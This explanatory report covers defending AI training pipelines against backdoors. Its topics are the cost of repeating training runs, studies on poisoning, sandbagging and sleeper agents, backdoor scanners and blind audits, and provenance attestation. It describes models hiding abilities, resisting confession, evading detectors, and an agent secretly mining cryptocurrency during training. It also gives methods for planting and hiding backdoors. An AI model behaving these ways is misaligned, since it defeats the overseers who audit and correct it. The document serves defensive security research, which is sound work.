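For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers share the work of repeating the run until they have covered every step. For most of the run, each step took the 48 processors about 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need around 22 minutes to repeat one. Repeating the whole run would take one H100 more than three and a half years, or a thousand of them less than two days. Until someone has checked every step, a matching final hash shows only that a user has the published file.

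### The cost of repeating a whole run

Dietrich and White's tools took about three minutes per release, so a volunteer can check every new version of a Python package.

OPEN-1B is small for a language model, but its training took about 32,000 processor-hours. The published cost of the Olmo 3 run works out to roughly $2 per processor-hour, and at that rate OPEN-1B's run would have cost about $64,000. Standard PyTorch would have processed the same text in around four days for less than $10,000. Most of the money therefore went on making the run easy to check. An auditor who repeated the whole run with the same software would pay about as much.

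A 2% overhead from a deterministic system would have added only $55,000 to the $2.75 million cost of Olmo 3's training run. If the run had needed to produce bit-for-bit identical results on every make of chip, and had slowed down as much as OPEN-1B did, the original and the repeat would each have cost at least $14 million.

Leading labs seldom publish what their largest runs cost. At Olmo 3's price per unit of computing, repeating a run that used a hundred times as much computing would cost $275 million. Checking a random 5% of it would cost about $14 million and have a 5% chance of catching a single altered segment. A full repeat would also occupy processors that the lab could use to train its next model, so labs are unlikely to repeat the run for every release. A lab might do so for a model that will control important systems, where an undetected backdoor could cost more than the repeat.

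Smaller stages take less compute to repeat in full. Post-training took only about a sixth of Olmo 3's schedule, and a lab could repeat just the attempts that led to the released model. Post-training also comes last, so no later training would weaken a change that an attacker made there.

### Who could repeat a secret run

Anyone can audit OPEN-1B because Gensyn published its data, training code and checkpoints. Most commercial labs keep at least some of these secret, so few people could check their runs.

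The easiest option is for a second team inside the lab to repeat part or all of the run on another cluster with separate administrators and credentials, as SolarWinds now does with its software builds. An intruder who controlled only the first cluster would then have trouble hiding the tampering. Using chips from another maker would add protection against a compromised driver or processor. But a senior employee with authority over both teams might approve the same malicious change for each, and outsiders would have to trust the lab's account of the result.

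The 2024 rounding method assumes a trusted auditor outside the company. The auditor would need the training data and at least one checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the model at that point in training. Even checking one late segment would mean giving the auditor something very close to the finished weights, which labs have spent years trying to protect from theft. The auditor could work on the lab's premises, but would then need a way to confirm that no one had tampered with the machines there. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are two attempts to avoid this problem.

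A lab could also prepare for an audit that may never happen. During training, it would publish hashes of its data, code and checkpoints, and store the files privately. If someone later suspected a backdoor, a court or regulator could order the training run repeated and use the hashes to check whether the lab had handed over the original files. Storing the files would take a lot of space. SciCheck saves space by deleting each batch of checkpoints once the verifier has chosen which to inspect, so the remaining segments cannot be checked later.

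### Stages that a hash can still check

Cesarano and Monperrus would keep ordinary hash checks for the stages that repeat exactly. These stages include data preparation, format conversion, and quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The checks are useful even to a lab that cannot make its training deterministic.

Data preparation includes removing duplicates, cleaning the text and dividing it into tokens. With the same raw files, program versions and settings, these steps should give the same output every time, and they need far less computing than training. A second team could repeat them and compare hashes of the output to check whether someone had added documents during preparation.

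Filters that use a model to score documents need more care. OPEN-1B's developers kept pages from one collection only if they had an educational score of at least 3. If a filter gave a page 3.0001 on one chip and 2.9999 on another, the page would appear in only one of the two datasets and their hashes would differ. Saving the scores with the documents would let a checker repeat the selection exactly and recalculate a sample of the scores separately.

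The order of the training data also matters. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that prepares data during training and keeps each overall batch identical when the number of graphics processors changes. With such a tool, a lab could record a hash of every batch and later show which data the run was supposed to receive at each step.

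Converting a trained model copies its weights into another file format, so an independent conversion should match exactly. Simple quantization is also repeatable because it rounds each weight by a fixed rule. Some quantization methods choose their settings by running the model on sample text, so a checker would need the same sample and a deterministic calculation. Merging several models by averaging their weights, as the Olmo 3 team did, should also be repeatable if everyone adds the weights in the same order.

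Checking these last stages takes little computation compared with training, and it removes a convenient opportunity for an attacker. Someone who altered the weights during conversion would not have to interfere with a training run, and the lab would still sign the result. For an open model, any user with the full-size weights can repeat the compression and compare the result with the smaller version on a model hub. For a secret model, the lab has to assign this check to someone who did not prepare the release.

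## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in trained models

Repeating a training run costs about as much as the original, so a lab would save a lot of money if it could inspect the finished model instead. FireEye could read SUNBURST's code once it suspected the Orion update, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. An investigator has to try different inputs until the model misbehaves, or look for statistical traces of a backdoor in its weights and internal activity.

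Researchers test detection methods by planting backdoors in their own models and then trying to find them. They can find many simple backdoors, but no method is reliable across different kinds, and attackers who know a method can sometimes train a model to evade it. For now, inspecting a model can add to checks on how it was made but cannot replace them.

### Bad data in a sound pipeline

A program can contain a planted backdoor only if someone has tampered with its source code, tools or build server. A model can also learn one from its training data, even when every machine and line of code works as intended. To plant it, an attacker may only have to publish text that a lab later collects.

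*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

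The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 after the trigger enough to show noticeable gibberish, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

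This result removes one reason for thinking that large models are safer, but the team tested a simple backdoor in models much smaller than the leading ones. It found the same pattern when it taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when it fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Nobody knows whether 250 documents could plant subtler sabotage in a leading model. A lab's filters might also remove pages of gibberish before training.

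Neither a provenance attestation nor an exact repeat of the run would expose poison in the declared data. Keeping the data would still help, because an investigator who later learned the trigger could search for the documents that contained it.

Later training can also strengthen a backdoor without anyone tampering with that stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to teach them to send users' questions to an outside server. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with clean data and unaltered code. The server supplied good answers, so using it earned higher rewards, and the models learned to use it for 40% to 98% of training questions. On unfamiliar questions, the rate reached 13% to 30%.

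Reinforcement learning, an ordinary training stage, made the planted flaw more active, which a compiler does not do to a flaw in source code. Reinforcement learning did not amplify a more weakly planted version. The models also needed internet access during training, so a lab that blocks unapproved connections would stop this particular attack even if it never discovered the poisoned data.

### Scanning for a trigger

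Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself, using three common signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of their poisoned training data when prompted in certain ways. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and often makes its answer much more predictable. Partial or slightly altered triggers also tend to work, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase. It collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs.

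*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of threats to AI agents, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, a harder case because the output varies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. If nearly all of the two million models on Hugging Face were clean, even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

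The scanner also depends on the model revealing its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone will be much harder to extract than fixed phrases, though the experiment did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

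In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that a defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, this shows only that the method can recognise a trigger already among the candidates. Discovering an unknown trigger may be much harder, since a defender could try every single token in a vocabulary of 50,000 but not all of the roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences.

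Ordinary weaknesses in the models caused many false leads. A typical random token made one model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Three automated methods of searching for effective prompts found ways around the models' safety training but never found the planted trigger.

A defender who has the original model can examine how its weights were changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's and calculates which tokens the changes affect most. Clean fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares the result with those from several clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

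| Method | What the defender has | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect model | 36 of 41 with fixed responses | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token search by Hughes and colleagues | The suspect model, the behaviour to look for, and a list containing the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many other tokens worked in some models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The suspect, its original and several clean fine-tuned models | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 small models | 0 of 6 clean models in a separate detection test |

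### Blind audits

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit, in which investigators did not know which models contained hidden behaviour. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, meaning they concealed an ability during tests, and showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. The team gave the other three odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators.

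A second team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity. It judged one of the five correctly, because it flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagging model. After another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models, it got two right. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. One team and five models can't establish a general success rate, but the investigators failed despite having far more access than an ordinary customer.

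Fine-tuning the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored their full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. To use this method, an auditor needs permission to change a copy of the weights and must already suspect which ability is missing.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the audit counted as a success if any were right.

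With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internal activity generally helped less. The hardest models were those that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools.

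One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. Access to the model's unusual input formats was more useful here than access to its internal activity, but companies' public chat services do not usually let users use those formats.

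### What a planted backdoor can show

If a method fails to find a planted backdoor, that is strong evidence of a weakness in the method, because a real attacker could plant the same backdoor. Finding the backdoor is weaker evidence that the method works, because researchers often use short, fixed triggers and add them by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow changes may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more gradually in training.

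A skilled attacker can also test a backdoor against published detection methods before using it. Khilar tried this by adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The detection method then failed on every model, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

Evading detection can make a backdoor less reliable and damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to train backdoors that left a model's internal activity unchanged on normal prompts. This worked for several models that became negative in tone after a trigger. But attacks meant to stop models from refusing harmful requests succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training, and the largest model tested lost about half its general ability.

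An attacker who can try a backdoor's trigger repeatedly may be content with one that works half the time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that began funding detection work in 2020. In one round, the four best detectors separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly when each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. In another round, weaker triggers reduced detection only slightly.

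Experiments with planted behaviour can also overstate what real attackers can do. The team that prepared Taylor and colleagues' models controlled the training and could tailor the models to mislead investigators. Someone who can only put text on the web has much less control over what a model learns.

### When detection is provably infeasible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the bank approves it.

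In their definition, normal training produces a classifier *h*, and the attacker's training produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. Given any input *x*, the key lets the attacker quickly find a similar input *x*′ for which *h*′(*x*′) is the opposite of *h*′(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h*′ from *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

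The paper proves two main results, for different kinds of tester:

- **A tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs.** An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor responds only to an input that contains a valid signature. The tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.
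- **A tester who also has the weights and training data.** An attacker can still hide a backdoor in two simple types of model: one that uses random Fourier features, and a neural network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for the Fourier model.

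The xz backdoor also required the attacker's signature, but Freund could still find its code. Similarly, the proof for arbitrary classifiers does not rule out finding the backdoor by examining the weights.

Neither proof shows that a backdoor in a modern language model can be hidden from someone who has the model's weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for deep networks whose first layer is random and compresses the input. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the idea to ordinary trained networks, but the original proofs do not apply to these networks, so the undetectability of its backdoors is only a conjecture.

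The theorem assumes the attacker controls training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data is more limited. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's method, so poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, which the weights do not supply. The result also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers.

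An intruder on a training cluster may therefore be able to hide a backdoor better than someone who poisons web pages. That is a strong reason to protect and check the training process even if model scanners improve. An auditor who repeated a run with the same random numbers would not detect the attack on random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier should supply the numbers, or that several servers should generate them together so that one honest server is enough.

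### What training records might reveal

The xz backdoor made failed logins about half a second slower. A backdoor in a model's weights doesn't have to slow the model down, because the model can do the same number of calculations per token as before. Investigators would have to look for other signs.

The loss curve would probably show little sign of 250 poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, each averaged 1,680 tokens. If one appeared in a batch of a million tokens, and the model's loss on each of the document's tokens were 10 units higher than usual, the average loss for the batch would rise by less than 0.02, which normal variation could easily hide. Recording the loss for each document would make gibberish easier to spot, but not poisoned text that reads naturally.

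A model's scores can improve as it acquires a backdoor. In Lai and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose from about 10% to 30% during reinforcement learning, so the run would have looked successful. A record of connections to the attacker's server would have been much more revealing, because the model made none on training questions for the first 144 steps but used the server for nearly every question by step 300.

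Auditors can miss an attack if they aren't looking for the right thing. Lai and colleagues asked an AI auditor to check a 1% sample of training transcripts from the Claude model. Even with its best instructions, it flagged 22 responses and was right about one. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the attack. They also cite an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a hidden outside connection and used processors to mine cryptocurrency during training. The training monitors missed it, but alerts from the cloud firewall exposed it.

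Evaluation scores sometimes give a hint that a model has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with matching models trained without the poison. Average scores on four general tests differed by no more than about 2.5%, but results on one of them, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10%. A lab would have to compare a suspect model with an earlier checkpoint instead, and ordinary training since that checkpoint could also have changed the score.

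### Recovering a model

Collin could repair xz by removing the malicious commits, but deleting poisoned documents from a dataset does not remove their effects on a model already trained on them. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering, correct the data or code, and train again from there.

This works well if an intruder altered the weights near the end of training and investigators know when. It saves little if poisoned documents are spread throughout the data. With 250 documents at random positions, the first would appear on average 0.4% of the way through the run. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of them, too few to produce a working backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. But Lai and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be almost inactive at one stage and become active in the next, so testing that checkpoint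 would not prove it safe.

Further training takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave after a trigger. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

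Later work found that hidden behaviours vary in how well they persist. Further training on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity and trains it to behave well anyway, made backdoor removal more effective when the trigger was unknown. Taylor and colleagues needed only one example to restore a hidden ability, but they warn that password-locked models may be easier to correct than models that hide abilities for other reasons.

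Removing parts of a model gives mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues cut half of the attention heads, the success rate of attacks on refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When the researchers cut 90% of a model to remove a backdoor that made its tone negative, the backdoor became more active and the model's general knowledge score fell to chance level.

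Finding traces of a trigger does not show which weights to repair. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the detection method had examined, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features reduced the triggered behaviour. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, but a lab recovering from an attack might not.

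A lab could keep using a repaired model and monitor it for signs that a backdoor is about to activate. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, simple monitors of internal activity separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. But in Taylor and colleagues' audit, the odd habits of harmless models caused false alarms in similar monitors. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee that a backdoor is completely removed.

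Such guarantees exist for some simpler tasks. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. The defence uses a technique that answers one question by asking several random, related questions, which makes it hard for an attacker to get a chosen trigger through. This requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers, which open-ended requests to a language model generally lack.

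## Protocols that attest how a model was made

Nobody can guarantee that a finished language model has no backdoor, so engineers also try to produce evidence of how it was made. Their main tool is a signed record called a provenance attestation. Producing one takes almost no computation compared with repeating a training run. However, the user has to trust whoever signed it, and much of the recent research is on reducing how much trust is needed.

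### Making and checking an attestation

Many attestations use in-toto, an open framework for signed records of each step in making software. Suppose a build platform compiles a calculator program. It hashes the input files ("materials" in in-toto) and the output files ("products"). It puts the hashes in a record with the name of the step and the command it ran, then signs the record. The project's owner can also sign a "layout" that lists the required steps, who may perform each one, and which files should pass between them. Someone who has the layout and the records can tell whether anyone skipped a step or changed a file between steps.

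Sigstore's tools can sign such a record without a permanent key. The platform proves its identity, for instance as a particular workflow on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The platform signs the record and discards the key, and the signature goes into a public log designed to reveal later edits. Users can check the log to confirm that the record was signed while the certificate was valid, and developers can watch it for signatures they didn't make.

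A user who downloads the calculator computes its hash, finds the same hash in the record, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. The user then knows that someone in control of the named identity claimed to have made this exact file from those inputs. Whether the claim is true depends on whether the platform is honest and secure, and whether the identity service and Sigstore issued the certificate to the right party. The inputs may also be malicious.

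### What each build level demands

The SLSA guidelines grade provenance by how hard it is to forge. The current version is 1.2, and SLSA defines these levels for builds:

| Build level | What it demands | What forging the provenance takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There may be no provenance to forge |
| 1 | A consistent build process and published provenance, which may be unsigned | Almost no effort |
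| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A platform that keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

Level 1 mainly catches mistakes, such as building from a commit that is missing from the public repository. Level 2 also deters people who would face consequences for tampering, such as employees who could be fired.

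A SLSA level applies to one artifact, not to its dependencies, so a Level 3 program can include a library with no provenance. Version 1.2 restored a separate track of levels for source code, which version 1.0 had dropped.

### Testing the levels on three attacks

A SLSA Level 2 provenance record could have correctly named the commit that SolarWinds's build server fetched, so SUNSPOT, the implant on that server, would not have needed to forge any provenance. An attacker may also be able to falsify a Level 2 record. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of a platform that generates provenance on the same machine as the build, where an attacker who controls the machine can get false values signed.

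SLSA Level 3 should prevent one build from leaving an implant for the next. But attackers who control the underlying build platform, as they did at SolarWinds, can still make it sign whatever they produce. SLSA's list of past attacks describes the higher levels only as making it harder for attackers to forge provenance and to stay on the platform. A proposed SLSA track for build environments aims to detect tampering with core components, which is closer to the protection SolarWinds needed.

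Build levels would have given some protection against a dishonest maintainer like Jia Tan. If distributions had accepted only tarballs that a Level 3 platform generated from the repository, Jia Tan could not have hidden the activating script in the xz tarball. But the rest of the backdoor was in the repository's test files, and correct provenance would have listed those files as genuine source.

SLSA's *Source* requires, at its highest level, that two trusted people review every change to a protected branch. Under that rule, Jia Tan could not have added the test files alone. Collin might still have approved them, because he would have expected such files to be unreadable. An earlier draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, excluded cases where reviewers are tricked or approve a change without looking at it.

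Provenance should work best when someone has pointed a pipeline at the wrong repository, as in the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026. SLSA's protection against build attacks depends on users comparing the provenance record with what they expect, such as the correct repository name.

LiteLLM's workflow was in a separate release repository, which was genuine, and this would have complicated the check. Even Level 1 provenance has to name a build's top-level input, but the lookalike might have appeared only among the files that the workflow fetched later, or not at all. A useful check would have had to cover those files too.

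### Records designed for models

The simplest record for a model is a signature on its weights, which ties the files to a publisher but records nothing about the training. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can include much more. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that produces a signed bill of materials for every model it trains.

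A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings to a training platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record of them. It then writes and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX, a common format for such lists. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures, or upload a file to see whether its hash matches the record.

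The platform does not let developers run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. It supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using TensorFlow. These are severe restrictions for a lab whose engineers constantly change their training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the platform as a proof of concept and suggest a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version.

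On a computer with one consumer graphics card, producing the record took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. A larger dataset would take longer to hash. At the speed Sigstore reported for signing a 14-gigabyte model, hashing the 5.5 trillion tokens from Olmo 3's first training stage, stored at four bytes each, would take a little under an hour, compared with the more than six weeks that stage took.

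*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a broader record for language models, with six kinds of claim about training:

- the datasets, their versions or hashes, and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts, configuration and commits
- the software dependencies and container image
- the main settings, including the learning rate, batch size and random seeds
- the type of processor, its drivers and its tools
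- the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and finished files

The trainer would issue these claims as in-toto statements, sign them through Sigstore and tie them to the model's hash. A "promotion gate" would check the claims before a model entered a company's systems, then allow, quarantine or block the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The paper describes a plan to measure the gate's delays and false alarms but reports no results.

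### The same poisoned dataset, caught and missed

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. Two reviewers approve the dataset, the training code and the settings, and sign a list of hashes for all three. The training platform hashes what the job loads and the checkpoint it produces, then signs a record linking these hashes. A gate compares the record with the approved list before the bank uses the checkpoint.

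The clean dataset's hash begins with 7c21. An attacker makes a copy with 250 extra documents that plant a backdoor, and the copy's hash begins with b4d9.

| Case | Approved dataset | Recorded dataset | Code and settings | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 7c21 | 7c21 | Match | Accept |
| Attacker swaps the dataset after approval | 7c21 | b4d9 | Match | Reject |
| Reviewers approve the poisoned dataset | b4d9 | b4d9 | Match | Accept |

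The attacker could get the poisoned dataset approved by publishing the 250 documents on web pages that the bank later collects. The platform would then train on exactly the data the reviewers had approved, and every hash would match. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which checks that a dataset has a valid structure but not whether somebody has poisoned it.

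The platform also has to hash the data the job actually reads. If it hashes the file an hour before training begins, an attacker can swap the file in between and restore it afterwards, much as SUNSPOT did with Orion's source code. Hashing each batch as the training program receives it would prevent this.

Even the record of the poisoned run could be useful if somebody later discovered the poison, because the bank could then search for every model trained on b4d9. Developers of image generators had no such records in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that many of them had used. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models.

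### The objection about the attestor

Cesarano and Monperrus object mainly that attestation moves the user's trust from the artifact to the attestor. If nobody can repeat a training run, the signed record is the only account of how the model was made.

SLSA's designers accept that people have to trust something, so their guidelines recommend choosing a few platforms to trust, protecting them well and automatically checking that artifacts came from them. This makes sense for open-source software, where users can trust a few build platforms instead of thousands of developers with upload rights.

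Attestation helps less when one company writes the training code, runs the cluster and signs the model. SLSA does not address producers who intend harm, so the company's customers would still mainly have to trust it. The company would benefit more, because an intruder or dishonest engineer who could not reach the signing system would struggle to produce a valid record.

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that in-toto and SLSA fit some models poorly, because these formats assume each artifact has one parent and comes from a repeatable process. A merged model has several parents because its developer combines the weights of existing models. A distilled model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, so it depends on both the teacher and the data used to query it.

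An in-toto record can list several input files, so a developer could include the hash of every parent model. The one-parent objection therefore seems overstated for a single step. Tracing the parents' histories is harder. A merged model could have a flawless record of the merge but no record of how a backdoored parent was made. AIBoMGen cannot yet automatically link one model's record to another's. Distillation is even harder to trace when the teacher runs on another company's servers, because the developer receives only the teacher's answers and has no weights to hash.

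Cesarano and Monperrus would also record release decisions, such as the safety score a checkpoint must reach. Changing the required score can change which checkpoint a lab releases, even if the data, code and settings stay the same.

### Three ways to rely less on the attestor

One reply to the objection is to have the chip sign the record, using a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Another is to prove mathematically that the trainer calculated correctly, as in *VeriLoRA* (2025). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with an optional enclave. The protocol in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update to the weights and recalculates a small share of them during training.

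| Approach | Largest model | Overhead | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave tested by Akgül and colleagues | Size not reported | 3–6% more time | The chip maker is honest and the enclave has no exploitable flaw |
| *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion weights, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the ordinary time per step | The cryptography is sound, and the starting model and data are clean |
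| Liu and Sharma's system | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The trainer cannot forge or alter the attesting program |

#### Trusted hardware

When software loads into an enclave, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user who knows the correct hash can check that the expected training program ran. The cluster's administrators should not be able to change the program without changing the hash.

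Vandendriessche and colleagues describe several systems that use hardware this way. Atlas records training steps in a tamper-evident log and relies on TDX, Intel's technology for isolating a whole virtual machine. AICert uses a security chip that measures the software a computer starts with, and ties those measurements to the dataset, settings and finished weights. AICert gives only a coarse view of what happens after startup.

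The 3–6% overhead in the table comes from protecting only part of a training run. Akgül and colleagues' enclave covered the program that chose the data and enforced the settings, but most of the training calculations took place outside it. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in 2026 that hardware attestation did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

Hardware attestation would protect against a dishonest administrator better than an ordinary signature does. It still relies on the chip maker as an attestor, and Vandendriessche and colleagues note a history of attacks that extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. The signed hash identifies the training program but does not show that the program is harmless.

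#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a checker that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. To prove how a model was trained, the trainer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the data and weights while keeping them secret. The trainer then expresses the training as a huge set of equations and proves knowledge of numbers that satisfy all of them.

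The checker has far less to do than the trainer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain sumcheck, one of the main methods, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random challenge, and a trainer who claims a false total will almost certainly fail. The trainer still has to account for every intermediate number. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so the software works through the model one layer at a time.

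Researchers reduce the work by proving a cheap kind of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer then calculates

*y* = (*W* + *BA*)*x*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *A* has eight rows and *B* has eight columns, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

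*VeriLoRA* lets the checker confirm, without seeing the data or the weights, that the trainer followed the agreed fine-tuning procedure. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. At 249 seconds per step, proving 3,000 steps would take one processor almost nine days. If the thousandfold overhead also applied to Olmo 3's $2.75 million run, proving it would cost about $2.75 billion.

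Akgül and colleagues report much faster proofs. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. When they altered the learning rate, the proof failed, as it should. But they don't name the model they used, and their reference list gets some researchers' names wrong, so *VeriLoRA* is a better guide to how long proving takes.

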